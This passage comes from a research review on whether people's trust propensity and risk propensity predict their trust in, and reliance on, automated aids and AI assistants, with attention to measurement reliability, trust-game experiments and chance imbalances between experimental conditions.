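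The tasks might also measure risk propensity better with larger sums. Frey and colleagues' participants could at most double or lose a bonus of 15 Swiss francs or 10 euros, and Holt and Laury's results suggest that people behave differently when more is at stake. But larger sums could change everyone's choices without making the ranking of people from least to most daring more consistent across tasks, and people's self-ratings were consistent without being tied to payment.

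### One trait or several?

*Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* describes a long-standing dispute in psychology and economics over whether risk propensity is one general trait or a collection of separate traits. If it is one trait, a single question should be enough to measure it, and mountaineers who keep all their savings in the bank should be rare. If it is a collection of traits, a person's score for climbing would be of little use in predicting how they handle money.

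Frey and colleagues conclude that both views are partly right. They used a statistical model in which each measure could reflect a general factor, *R*, as well as narrower factors for health, finance, recreation, impulsivity, traffic, work and lottery choices. *R* accounted for 61% of the variation that the model explained, and the narrower factors for 39%. The retest correlation of *R* was 0.85, higher than that of almost any single measure. These results support the idea of a general trait, but the model explained only 31% of all the variation in the measures, so *R* accounted for about 19% of the total. *R* also explained little or none of the variation in the behavioural tasks.

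Studies of behaviour outside the laboratory also give mixed results. Dohmen and colleagues compared how well several measures predicted behaviours such as owning shares, smoking and choice of occupation, and found that the general question was the best all-round predictor. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues' 2005 version of *Individual Risk Attitudes* reports that the general question predicted all the behaviours studied, while the standard lottery measure did not. But it also reports that the best predictor of any one behaviour was usually a question about that context, such as finance or health.

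Another doubt is whether risk propensity is stable, since Sitkin and Pablo argued in 1992 that it changes with experience. They defined it as a person's *current* tendency to take or avoid risks, which persists through habit but grows when risks turn out well. The high retest correlations don't refute this, because most people probably had no dramatic wins or losses in those six months. Bagaïni and colleagues found that retest correlations fall substantially over longer intervals, as one would expect if experience slowly changes people. For an hour-long experiment, the trait is probably stable enough if participants answer before they use the aid.

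### Choosing a measure for a trust experiment

The best measure depends on what participants stand to lose. In the image experiment, they might earn points that have no value outside the task. An error would then have little effect on them, except perhaps on their pride, and there is no obvious domain of risk to ask about. The general risk question is a sensible default, or Meertens and Lion's seven items if the study has room for another minute of questions. If the scores don't predict reliance, this may be because the task involved hardly any risk.

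If each wrong answer costs money, a question about financial risk is a better match. The experimenter could add Holt and Laury's list of lottery choices, with real prizes about as large as the sums at stake in the main task. The list fits best if participants know that the aid is right 80% of the time, because they also know the odds in the lotteries. The balloon task is closer to an experiment in which participants have to discover the aid's accuracy. But a correlation between balloon scores and reliance might then only show that some people learn odds faster than others.

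For a driving simulator or a staged evacuation, questions about driving or about health and safety make more sense than lotteries. Even these questions may predict behavior poorly if participants treat a virtual crash as losing a game. An experimenter can check for this by asking participants how dangerous the situation felt.

A measure's reliability matters as much as its fit. Bagaïni and colleagues report an average reliability of 0.25 for behavioural tasks and 0.61 for self-ratings. If the true correlation between risk propensity and reliance were 0.30, and the experimenter measured reliance perfectly, the observed correlation would be about 0.15 with a behavioural task and 0.23 with a self-rating. An 80% chance of detecting the correlation would then take around 350 people with the behavioural task and about 140 with the self-rating. An experimenter who can include only one measure should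 therefore usually choose a self-rating.

In Frey and colleagues' data, the general risk question, a single item, correlated at 0.57 with *R*, so it captured only about a third of the variation in the general trait. DOSPERT's health items correlated more strongly, at 0.79, although this may be partly because many of the measures behind *R* concerned drinking, smoking and drugs. If the general question fails to predict reliance, a broader measure or one about the relevant domain might still do so.

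A short scale also can't show why someone takes risks. A participant who enjoys danger and one who doesn't notice it could both call themselves willing to take risks, but a warning about the image aid's errors might change only the second one's behaviour. To tell them apart, the experimenter would also have to ask how risky they think it is to accept the aid's verdicts.

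## How well does trust propensity predict trust and reliance?

Trust propensity predicts trust in a machine more consistently than it predicts reliance. People with high scores trust a machine more at the start, and some of that difference can last for dozens of trials, but they don't consistently follow its advice more often.

Meta-analyses give only a rough idea of how strongly trust propensity predicts trust. *Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019) summarises a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and others, in which a robot's performance was the most important predictor of trust, but far fewer studies had looked at differences between people. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) reports that later meta-analyses, by Hancock and others on robots and by Kaplan and others on AI, did find that characteristics of the person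 matter. But that category includes mood, personality and self-confidence as well as trust propensity, so estimates for trust propensity alone have to come from individual experiments.

### Before people know the system

Mayer and colleagues' model implies that trust propensity matters most when people know nothing about the machine. Gallimore and colleagues cite support for this from research on trust in general, including Alarcon and others (2016), and from a study of automation by Merritt and Ilgen (2008). That study found that dispositional trust and extraversion were related to trust in the automation, particularly early on.

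In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people an AI assistant for spotting grammatical errors, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. They scripted its answers to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time, respectively. Before each task, participants estimated the chance that the assistant's next answer would be right. Estimates were 8.4 percentage points higher for each extra point of trust propensity on a scale from 1 to 5, and 7.3 points higher after adjusting for AI literacy and how much people like thinking hard.

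That is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.35 between people's trust propensity and their average estimate. Some of these estimates were not first impressions, because participants had already used the assistant for a different task before they began the second and third tasks. Their opinion of it partly carried over. Those who ended one task 10 points more optimistic began the next about 3 points higher.

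Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *More Than a Feeling*, found a similar correlation, 0.42, between propensity and initial trust in a humanoid household robot. With only 28 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.69. People with high propensity also felt less anxious about the robot, and less anxious people trusted it more. Miller and colleagues suggest that propensity increases trust by reducing anxiety, but participants answered all these questions at about the same time, so the data can't show which came first.

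The timing may also have inflated the correlation. Participants filled in the propensity questionnaire after they had unboxed the robot, watched a demonstration and given an interview. If the demonstration impressed them, it could have raised their scores for trust in automation in general as well as in this robot. The two questionnaires also had similar items. One included "I usually trust automated technology until there is a reason not to" and the other "I trust the robot", both on a 7-point scale of agreement, so people who tend to agree with statements would score high on both.

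A simple model shows how much this can matter. If a share *s* of the variation in both scores comes from the same habit of answering, then

observed correlation = (1 − *s*) × true correlation + *s*.

If *s* is 0.2, a true correlation of 0.28 shows up as 0.42. Random error in the answers lowers the observed correlation, so the true correlation isn't necessarily below 0.42. But a correlation between two similar questionnaires from the same sitting is weak evidence of how much the trait matters. This problem affects Biswas and colleagues' result less, because participants estimated a percentage instead of agreeing with another statement about trust.

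### How long does the difference last?

As people see what a machine can do, their expectations should depend less on their propensity. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives a benchmark for how fast this should happen. Suppose someone's initial expectation, *b*, counts for as much as *m* trials they have already seen. If the machine is then right *s* times in *n* trials, their new expectation is

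(*m* × *b* + *s*) ÷ (*m* + *n*).

If two people see the same results, the gap between their estimates shrinks to *m* ÷ (*m* + *n*) of its original size. Biswas and colleagues used this benchmark and found that participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have.

The table shows both speeds for two people checking images. At first, one expects the aid to be right 60% of the time and the other expects 80%. Each expectation counts as much as ten trials.

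| Images seen | Gap if both follow Bayes' rule | Gap if both move half as far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 40 | 4 points | 9 points |
| 100 | 2 points | 6 points |

On these assumptions experience does take over, but an experiment with 20 or 30 trials would end while much of the initial difference remained.

Miller and colleagues' results look like a faster version of this. Their robot drove towards each participant twice, and participants told it to stop when they began to feel uncomfortable. The correlation between propensity and trust was initially 0.42, then 0.40 after the first approach and 0.20 after the second, when it was no longer significant. But a correlation that stops being significant hasn't necessarily changed. A standard test for comparing correlations from the same people gives a *p*-value of about 0.11 for the fall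 from 0.42 to 0.20, and about 0.05 for the fall from 0.40 to 0.20. The correlation between negative attitudes towards robots and trust didn't weaken. It was −0.47 before the first approach and −0.57 after the second.

Trust propensity still predicted trust at the end of a longer experiment. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 people tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. On each of 40 trials they chose between two pictures, saw an automated aid's recommendation, chose again and learned whether they were right. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. After the last trial, people who had scored 10 points higher on propensity trusted the aid 4.5 points more (both out of 100). People whose aid was 10 percentage points more reliable trusted it about 13 points more. Propensity also predicted people's answers to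 two trust questionnaires after the experiment.

Yang and colleagues found no sign that propensity affected how much trust rose or fell from one trial to the next. Initial differences in trust may still shrink over time, since shrinkage would be very hard to see in single trials. For the 20-point gap in the table to fall to 9 points over 40 trials, the two people's changes in trust would have to differ by less than 0.3 points per trial on average. In the experiment, trust typically rose by 1 or 2 points after a correct recommendation and fell by 4 or 5 after a wrong one, with large differences between people. Participants also first rated their trust after the first trial, so the results can't show how strong the association between propensity and trust was at the start.

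Trust propensity still affected trust after 40 trials with feedback, so the claim that it matters only at the beginning is too strong. The effect may disappear after longer exposure.

### Does the trait predict what people do?

The evidence that trust propensity predicts reliance is weaker and more mixed than the evidence that it predicts trust. *Trusting Robocop* cites research in which propensity predicted both, even after accounting for general personality traits. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a paper about reliance on AI assistance, cites two studies in which propensity did not predict reliance.

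The most detailed null results come from *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023). It reanalysed three experiments in which people searched buildings with a simulated robot. At each building, the robot recommended whether to put on protective gear. Wearing the gear caused a short delay, but going without it when there was a threat caused a virtual death and a long delay.

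Disposition to trust didn't predict whether people followed the robot's first recommendation in any of the three experiments. In two of them, it didn't predict how often people followed later recommendations either. In the third, people followed the robot about 5 percentage points less often for each additional point they scored on the scale. The scores in that experiment were unrelated to the first five choices, and the robot made its first mistake at the sixth building, so people with higher scores may have reacted more strongly to its mistakes. Gurney and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

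These results are weaker evidence about propensity to trust machines than they seem, because the questionnaire measured propensity to trust people. Its items covered whether most people keep their promises and whether professionals are competent. The two kinds of propensity are only moderately related.

Whether people followed the robot's first recommendation predicted their later choices better than the questionnaire did. Those who followed it accepted later recommendations about 9, 4 and 12 percentage points more often in the three experiments than those who did not. Gurney and colleagues suggest that early behaviour may reflect a person's predisposition more accurately than a questionnaire does. But the first choice is also a sample of the behaviour they were trying to predict. And because people make that choice after the robot has begun giving explanations, an experimenter who varies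 the explanations can't treat it as a characteristic people brought with them.

In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants chose on each trial whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them, and those with a higher propensity to trust automation let the AI answer more questions. This held even when the analysis included participants' current estimates of the AI's accuracy, so the trait may also affect reliance in ways that don't depend on those estimates.

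Trust propensity probably has only a small effect on reliance through those estimates. One extra point of propensity raises the initial estimate by 8.4 points. Judging by how strongly estimates predicted delegation, that would raise the chance of delegating a question from 50% to about 53% or 54%. Such a small difference is hard to detect because many other things affect whether people rely on a machine. If the resulting correlation were 0.1, an experimenter would need about 780 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it.

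The table shows the correlations. Those for Miller and colleagues are as reported. The others are rough conversions from the reported statistics, adjusted for the experimental conditions.

| Outcome | Study | People | Correlation with propensity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected accuracy before each task | Biswas and colleagues | 240 | 0.35 |
| Trust before the robot's first approach | Miller and colleagues | 28 | 0.42 |
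| Trust after one approach, after two | Miller and colleagues | 28 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| Trust after 40 trials | Yang and colleagues | 75 | 0.31 |
| Distance kept from the robot, first and second approach | Miller and colleagues | 28 | 0.10, −0.19 |
| Following the first recommendation | Gurney and colleagues | 198, 48, 148 | 0.08, 0.00, −0.03 |
| Following later recommendations | Gurney and colleagues | 198, 49, 148 | 0.07, 0.05, −0.24 |

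Neither correlation between trust propensity and distance differs significantly from zero. A negative correlation would mean that more trusting people let the robot come closer. However, how close someone lets a robot come is an odd measure of reliance.

### Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers

Chung and Yang sorted people by how their trust developed over time, because two people can have the same average trust even if one person's trust was steady and the other's kept changing. In their experiment, 130 participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an automated detector indicated whether a person was hiding in any of four drone photos. Participants had to leave the steering task to look at the photos themselves. The detector was right 62% to 70% of the time, and participants rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials.

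Chung and Yang fitted a model to each person's ratings, assuming that every success or failure of the detector shifts trust by an amount that depends on the person. They then clustered people by their average trust and by how poorly the model fit their ratings.

- *Bayesian decision makers* (91 people) had fairly high trust that rose and fell much as the model predicted.
- *Disbelievers* (25 people) had very low trust throughout.
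- *Oscillators* (14 people) had trust that swung too widely for the model to follow.

"Bayesian" here describes a smooth pattern of change and doesn't mean that these people's trust was accurate. Judging by the group's averages, their initial trust seems to have counted for more than all 100 trials together, although a few very stubborn people could have raised those averages. The average disbeliever gave a failure about 15 times the weight of a success.

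Participants answered questionnaires on 28 characteristics before the experiment. Seven differed significantly between the groups: masculinity (belief in traditional gender roles), positive mood, extraversion, neuroticism, intellect, the expectation that autonomous systems improve one's work, and the high-expectations part of the perfect automation schema. Neither trust propensity nor risk propensity differed significantly. Disbelievers scored lower on trust propensity than Bayesian decision makers (3.05 against 3.29 out of 5). The difference, about half a standard deviation, isn't small, but with only 25 disbelievers it could be due to chance.

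The list of seven is uncertain because chance alone would be expected to produce one or two significant differences in 28 tests, and none of the seven would pass a strict correction for the number of tests. The two characteristics about expectations are also similar in content to trust propensity, so it would be rash to conclude that expectations matter and propensity doesn't.

Chung and Yang then used the seven characteristics to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that predicts a person's type. The tree was right for 70.0% of people. Classifying everyone as a Bayesian decision maker, without using the questionnaires, would have been just as accurate, because 91 of the 130 participants (70.0%) were of that type.

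The tree's 70.0% accuracy may be too favourable, because it seems to include the people Chung and Yang used to build the tree. They set aside a fifth of the sample, or 26 people, to test it, but no number of correct classifications out of 26 gives 70.0%. They also report that the tree correctly classified 88% of disbelievers and every oscillator, which matches 22 of 25 and 14 of 14 in the full sample. If the 70.0% does cover the full sample, the tree misclassified 36 of the 91 Bayesian decision makers, and about half of the people it classed as disbelievers or oscillators were neither. The tree needs testing on new people before experimenters use it to screen participants.

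### Worse calibrated, or only more trusting?

People who expect more of every machine are worse calibrated with an inaccurate one but may be better calibrated with an accurate one. Suppose someone of average trust propensity expects Biswas and colleagues' assistant to be right 65% of the time on every task, and someone one point higher on the scale expects about 73%. With the 30% accurate grammar checker, the more trusting person overestimates accuracy by 43 points and the average person by 35. With the 90% accurate picture assistant, the more trusting person underestimates accuracy by 17 points and the average person by 25. Whether someone over-relies or under-relies therefore depends on the machine as well as the trait.

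Chung and Yang's experiment shows that low trust can reduce performance even when the machine is poor. Disbelievers followed the detector without looking at the photos on 18% of trials, compared with 42% for Bayesian decision makers. The extra checking did not significantly improve their threat detection, and they lost so many points in the steering task that their total score was 11% lower. Disbelievers were only slightly lower in trust propensity, however, so this is evidence about the effects of distrust rather than the effects of trust propensity.

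If people with high trust propensity are also worse at telling good advice from bad, their trust or reliance should depend less on how reliable the system is, which would appear as a statistical interaction between propensity and reliability. Yang and colleagues tested for this interaction in how trust changed from trial to trial and found none, but they had only about 25 people at each level of reliability. Even if the true correlation between propensity and trust were 0.5 with one aid and 0.1 with another, a study with groups that size would detect a significant difference only about a third of the time. Chung and Yang's detectors were too similar in reliability, at 62% to 70%, to test for the interaction.

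None of these studies answers the calibration question in its main results, because none relates propensity to over-reliance and under-reliance separately. Two collected suitable data. Yang and colleagues recorded people's answers before and after advice, which would show how often high and low scorers switched to right and wrong recommendations. Biswas and colleagues have a larger sample, and each participant worked at all three levels of accuracy. Letting the AI answer was nearly always a mistake on grammar, where it did worse than chance, and usually sensible on pictures. If high scorers delegated more on both tasks equally, they would just be more trusting, but if they delegated more mainly on grammar, they would be worse at judging when to rely on the AI. Even then, the task itself could explain the difference, because the grammar assistant was always the inaccurate one.

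## Does risk propensity make people rely more on machines?

There is little evidence that people who are more willing to take risks rely more on machines, and no general reason to expect it. Using a machine is sometimes the risky choice and sometimes the safe one, so the same trait can increase reliance in one task and reduce it in another. Economists have tested whether trusting another person is a kind of gamble, but there is little direct evidence about machines.

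### The machine can be the gamble or the safe option

Suppose, as in the earlier lottery example, that the value, or utility, of points to a risk-averse person is the square root of their number. This person can do a task by hand for a sure 5 points, or give it to an aid that earns 10 points with a probability of 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The aid earns more on average (0.6 × 10 = 6 points), but its average utility is 0.6 × √10 = 1.90, which is less than the utility of working by hand (√5 = 2.24), so the person works by hand.

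If the two options trade places, the same person chooses the aid.

| By hand | With the aid | Higher average | Risk-averse choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points for certain | 10 points with probability 0.6 | Aid (6 against 5) | By hand (2.24 against 1.90) |
| 10 points with probability 0.6 | 5 points for certain | By hand (6 against 5) | Aid (2.24 against 1.90) |

By the standard of average points, this person under-relies on the aid in the first row and over-relies on it in the second. Someone who enjoys risk does the opposite. For example, if their utility is the *square* of the points, the sure option is worth 25 to them and the gamble 60.

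Risk aversion changes the decision only when the options are fairly close. In the first row, a person who cares only about the average outcome would use any aid that succeeds more than 50% of the time, while the risk-averse person would want at least 71%. Both would reject an aid that succeeds 40% of the time and use one that succeeds 90% of the time.

In many experiments, neither option is safer. A participant checking images gains the same from a right answer, and loses the same from a wrong one, whether they follow the aid or their own judgment. If *W* is the utility of being right and *L* the utility of being wrong, the advantage of following the aid is

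(*p*(aid) − *p*(self)) × (*W* − *L*),

where each *p* is the chance of being right. *W* is greater than *L* for cautious and daring people alike, so both should follow whichever is more likely to be right. Risk propensity drops out.

Risk propensity matters again if people can give up part of their reward to be certain of the right answer. Suppose a right answer earns 10 points, and a participant can spend 3 points on a check that always reveals it. Accepting the verdict of an aid that is right 80% of the time earns 8 points on average, while checking earns a sure 7. Someone who cares only about the average accepts the aid's verdict, but a risk-averse participant whose utility is the square root of points checks, because checking has a utility of 2.65 and accepting has an average utility of 2.53. Risk propensity might therefore predict how carefully people monitor a machine better than it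 predicts whose judgment they prefer.

The direction of the effect can vary within one task. In Gurney and colleagues' building searches, the robot advised people either to wear protective gear, which was the cautious choice, or to go without it, which was a gamble. Cautious people should follow the first kind of advice more often than risk-takers and the second kind less often, and these differences could cancel out in an overall compliance rate.

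### Is trusting a person like buying a lottery ticket?

In a trust game, one player (the investor) can keep some money or send it to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies whatever the investor sends, and the stranger decides how much to return. If investors see this as a bet on the stranger's honesty, those who are more willing to take risks should send more.

Eckel and Wilson's *Is trust a risky decision?* (2004) tested this with 116 investors, each paired with a student at another university. Investors could keep 10 experimental dollars or lend them all. A loan doubled, and the borrower could return any amount from 0 to 20. About 82% of investors made the loan, and the most common repayment was 10.

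Eckel and Wilson measured risk attitudes in three ways: Holt and Laury's lottery list, a choice between a sure 10 dollars and a card gamble with payoffs like those of the loan, and a 40-question survey of sensation-seeking. None of the three correlated significantly with lending (0.06, 0.02 and 0.07). Sensation-seeking predicted lending once the analysis included how much investors expected to get back, but nearly all of this effect came from questions about topics such as drinking, drugs and sex. Expected repayment had a larger effect. But investors stated their expectations after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice.

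These results don't rule out a link between risk attitudes and trust. The 95% confidence interval for the lottery correlation runs from about −0.12 to 0.24. If the list is as unreliable as the average behavioural task, random error would also halve the correlation, so the true correlation could be nearly 0.5. In *Measuring Individual Risk Attitudes in the Lab*, a risk questionnaire gave stable results over a year but the list didn't, which is another reason to doubt the list.

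Houser, Schunk and Winter (2010), in *Distinguishing trust from risk*, dealt with this problem by checking whether the lottery list predicted behavior in a similar game without trust. Their 204 investors could send any part of 10 units, and the amount sent then tripled. For some investors, another person decided how much to return. For others, a computer drew the amount from a distribution based on people's decisions in an earlier experiment, and the investors saw a graph of that distribution. Houser and colleagues sorted investors into three types by their lottery choices. The table combines the two versions with a computer and, separately, the two with a person.

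| Type of investor | Sent at least 4 units, computer decides | Sent at least 4 units, person decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-averse | 61% (20 of 33) | 61% (23 of 38) |
| Risk-neutral | 67% (33 of 49) | 71% (25 of 35) |
| Risk-seeking | 92% (24 of 26) | 70% (16 of 23) |

Houser and colleagues conclude that risk attitudes predict how much people invest when a computer decides the return, but not when a person does. The evidence that risk attitudes predict investment with the computer is stronger than the evidence that the two games differ. The gap between risk-seeking and risk-averse investors was 32 percentage points with the computer and 9 with a person, but a rough test of whether those gaps differ gives a *p*-value between about 0.1 and 0.2. The pattern appeared only after people were sorted into three risk types, and lottery scores had no significant simple correlation with investment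 in either game. The list of lottery choices allows 121 ways to sort people into three types, although Houser and colleagues limited their options by basing the boundaries on patterns that Holt and Laury had singled out.

### Aversion to betrayal

People may treat a stranger differently from a lottery because being cheated feels worse than being unlucky. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, measured this aversion. Participants could take a sure $10 or a gamble that paid either $15 or $8, and they stated the lowest chance of $15 they would accept. They got the gamble if the actual chance, which they didn't know, was at least that high. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should say 2/7, or about 29%.

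| What decided the outcome | People | Average minimum chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance, with nobody else affected | 25 | 37% |
| Chance, with a second person's payment also at stake | 29 | 32% |
| The second person | 31 | 54% |

In the last version, the second person earned $15 by choosing the good outcome for the participant and $22 by choosing the bad one. Participants stated the minimum chance of a good outcome they would require, not the chance they expected, so a low opinion of strangers gave them no reason to state a higher minimum. The higher figure therefore suggests that they disliked the prospect of betrayal itself, unless some of them confused the chance they required with the chance they expected.

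Bohnet and Zeckhauser express the minimum as

(*S* − *B*) ÷ (*G* − *B*),

where *S*, *G* and *B* are the utilities of the sure, good and bad outcomes. Betrayal lowers *B*, which raises the minimum. Using dollars as a stand-in for utility, a minimum of 32% means that the bad outcome felt like getting $7.65, and 54% means that it felt like $4.13. On this rough estimate, betrayal felt like losing another $3.50.

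Other motives may work in the opposite direction. *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) contrasts aversion to betrayal with a principled willingness to trust. That willingness could explain why people sometimes take risks on strangers.

### Which of these results could carry over to machines?

Aversion to betrayal is the least likely to carry over to machines, at least in full. An image aid that gives a wrong verdict doesn't do so to profit at the user's expense. In *Trust in humans and robots* (Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, 2019), people played trust games with humans and with robots programmed to return money as humans had done. They invested similar amounts in both, but their social emotions afterwards differed. If fear of betrayal greatly reduced investment, we would expect people to have invested more in the robots.

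Average investments were also similar in Houser and colleagues' experiment, at 5.2 and 5.0 units in the two versions with a computer and 4.4 and 5.5 in the two with a person. But 15% of investors sent nothing when a person decided the return, compared with 6% when a computer did. Fear of betrayal may keep a minority from investing while having little effect on everyone else.

Houser and colleagues' result with the computer is a better guide to reliance on machines, since that also involves no human trustee. The result should apply best when relying on the machine is the risky option, a safe alternative exists and people know the odds. Investors in the experiment could always keep their money and had seen a graph of likely returns, but people deciding whether to use a new AI system often don't have comparable information about the odds.

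Not knowing the odds may deter people more than risk itself does. In experiments by Houser and colleagues where a person decided the return, 23% of investors who had no information about past returns sent nothing, compared with 6% of those who had that information. The researchers ran these two versions more than a year apart, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a cautious person who avoids an unfamiliar aid may mainly want to know its track record.

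The lack of a correlation in Eckel and Wilson's experiment is harder to apply to machines. Depending on the version, between 29% and 58% of their investors doubted that they had a human partner. The results were similar for those who believed they did. The doubters probably weren't thinking about a machine's abilities, and Eckel and Wilson suspect these investors were deciding whether to trust the experimenters.

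### Direct evidence from human-automation studies

Hass gave students several trust questionnaires and DOSPERT, the questionnaire about risk-taking in different areas of life. In the first of two studies, with 349 students, overall risk-taking scores had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.08 with three measures of trust in automation and one of trust in people, and none of these correlations was significant.

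The second study also measured reliance. In it, 244 students checked 100 photographs of skin for cancer, and for each one chose whether to judge it themselves or let an automated system decide. They learned the right answer each time and believed that a gift card of up to $8 depended on their performance. The students used the system on just over a third of the photographs. It was right 60% of the time, while they were right about 67% of the time when they judged for themselves.

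Risk-taking scores had a correlation of 0.05 with use of the system (95% confidence interval about −0.08 to 0.17), so a strong relationship in this task is unlikely. But a right diagnosis counted the same whether the student or the system made it, so risk propensity should not affect how much people use the system in this task. Hass had expected risk-averse students to use the system less, which would make sense if they saw it as the riskier option. It isn't obvious that they did, since both the system and the task were unfamiliar.

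The students may have done the task themselves for reasons that had little to do with risk. Those who said afterwards that they had wanted to master the task used the system much less (a correlation of −0.61). The strongest correlation between any general trust questionnaire and use of the system was 0.16.

Chung and Yang's null result for risk propensity concerns trust ratings, and a person could trust a detector as much as others do but still check it more often. Other researchers have measured risk attitudes without making them the main question. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) mentions that an earlier investment chatbot experiment by Morana and others controlled for people's individual level of risk.

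A better test would give the same people both versions of the example at the start of this section, with real money at stake. Risk-averse people should avoid the aid when it is the gamble and prefer it when it is the safe option. A study that averaged the two versions could find no correlation even if risk propensity had a strong effect in each one.

### Higher stakes and perceived risk

Some studies of risk and reliance vary what participants can lose or ask how risky the situation seems, but don't measure risk propensity. Higher stakes could change everyone's reliance even if all participants were equally willing to take risks.

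Shaw (2022) varied the stakes in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*. Thirty people each received $50 and could lose either $10 or $40 of it by scoring below a set standard. They used simulated drones to stop enemies from reaching a no-fly zone, while an autonomous teammate did the same in a neighbouring area. Participants could also attack enemies in the teammate's area.

The scoring made stepping in the safer choice for people who were confident of hitting the target. Destroying the more valuable kind of enemy in the teammate's area earned a participant 30 points. Leaving it to the teammate earned 50 if the teammate destroyed it but lost 30 if the enemy got through. Stepping in therefore earned more points on average only if the teammate had less than a 75% chance of success, since 50 × 0.75 − 30 × 0.25 = 30.

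People with $40 at stake stepped in more often than those with $10, but their scores weren't significantly higher. Shaw suggests that high stakes may lead people to under-rely on automation and create unnecessary work for themselves. But the extra work may have helped, since the $40 group let fewer enemies through, and a study with only 30 participants could miss a real difference in scores. People with more to lose may also have tried harder at everything, whatever they thought of their teammate.

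*In Automation We Trust?*, by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, describes an experiment by Lyons and Stokes that found the opposite effect. Its 40 participants relied more on automation in riskier scenarios, although Pearson and colleagues question whether the advice from the human source was consistent. Both results could be right if participants saw automation as the gamble in Shaw's task and as the safe option in Lyons and Stokes's.

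Pearson and colleagues measured perceived risk in a similar task. A map and a human intelligence officer recommended different routes for a military convoy, and 126 students chose the route they thought safest. Those who considered the situation riskier trusted the officer more, but perceived risk didn't predict trust in the map. The students answered a single question about risk after choosing a route, so their view of the two sources could have influenced their answers.

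Perceived risk can also depend on how a system behaves. In an online experiment with 1,256 people, Reani and colleagues varied how human-like a financial adviser AI seemed. People who found it more human-like trusted it more, and because they trusted it more, they saw less risk in following its advice. But among people who knew a lot about finance, seeing the AI as human-like was associated with *higher* perceived risk. A risk rating taken after people have used an AI therefore partly reflects the AI's design, so it can't be used to measure their risk propensity before the experiment.

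## Why does the spread of these traits across conditions matter?

If people with high trust propensity trust an aid more, average trust ratings will be higher in a condition that happens to contain more of them, even if the aid behaves the same way in every condition. An experimenter can't distinguish this from an effect of the aid's behaviour using the average ratings alone.

### How a gap in a trait becomes a false effect

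In the image experiment, suppose that each participant's trust is

trust = *a* + *t* × notes + *g* × propensity + everything else,

where "notes" is 1 for participants whose aid adds notes of doubt and 0 for the others. The experimenter wants to know *t*, the effect of the notes. The slope, *g*, is how much trust rises with each unit of trust propensity. Taking the average for each condition and subtracting one from the other removes *a* and leaves

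observed difference = *t* + *g* × (gap in propensity) + noise.

Johansson and Nordin (2020), in *Inference in experiments conditional on observed imbalances in covariates*, derive the same result for any number of traits. Random assignment makes the gap zero on average over all possible shuffles of the list of names, but the experimenter uses only one shuffle.

Trust and propensity are both measured here in standard deviations. When people are randomly assigned to conditions, with *n* people in each, the difference in average propensity between two conditions has a standard deviation of √(2/*n*). For 20 people per condition, that is 0.32, so the difference exceeds half a standard deviation in about one experiment in nine. A difference of that size is easy to overlook in the raw scores. In Chung and Yang's data, half a standard deviation was only about a quarter of a point on a 5-point scale.

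If the slope is 0.4, close to the correlations that Biswas and Miller and their colleagues found between propensity and early trust, a gap of half a standard deviation in propensity between the groups changes the observed difference in trust by 0.2. If the notes really raise trust by 0.2, the experimenter will on average find an effect of 0.4 when the more trusting group got the notes, and no effect when the other group did.

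| | 20 people per condition | 100 people per condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of the gap in propensity | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Chance of a gap above 0.5 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Typical shift in the result from that gap | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Typical shift from everything else | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Smallest difference that is statistically significant | 0.64 | 0.28 |

Small experiments are common in this field. Shaw's drone experiment, for example, had 30 participants, and Lyons and Stokes's had 40, as did the image experiment.

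Large gaps are also more likely when there are more conditions to compare. With five conditions of 20 people there are ten pairs, and the chance that at least one pair differs by more than half a standard deviation is about one in two. Measuring more traits has a similar effect. If trust propensity and risk propensity are unrelated, the chance that two conditions differ by that much on at least one of them is about one in five. But a gap does no harm if the slope is zero, and risk propensity may well have no effect on trust in the image aid.

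The table also shows that propensity accounts for a fairly small part of the chance variation in the result. With a slope of 0.4, its share is 16% (0.4 squared). The rest comes from everything else about the participants, such as eyesight, mood or patience, which can differ by chance even between groups with identical propensity scores. Using 100 people per condition makes all these chance differences smaller but leaves propensity's share at 16%.

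Conditions can also have the same average propensity but a different spread. One might contain only moderate people, while the other is half enthusiasts and half sceptics. This doesn't affect average trust if each extra point of propensity adds the same amount of trust, but it can if that amount varies. For example, if strong sceptics ignore the aid and everyone else uses it about equally, the mixed group will rely on it less.

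### Don't significance tests already allow for this?

A significance test already allows for chance differences in propensity between conditions. It compares the difference in results between conditions with the variation among people in the same condition. Differences in propensity add to that variation, so the difference between conditions must be larger to be significant. With 20 people per condition, it has to reach 0.64, partly because one group may happen to be more trusting.

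In *Randomisation in Clinical Trials*, Senn (2026) defends this logic against the philosopher John Worrall, who argued that some confounding factor is probably unbalanced in any trial because there are indefinitely many possible ones. Senn replies that only the factors' combined effect matters, and that researchers can estimate its size from the differences among people who received the same treatment. He adds that if every factor were known to be balanced, the usual analysis would be wrong, because it would allow for differences that weren't there.

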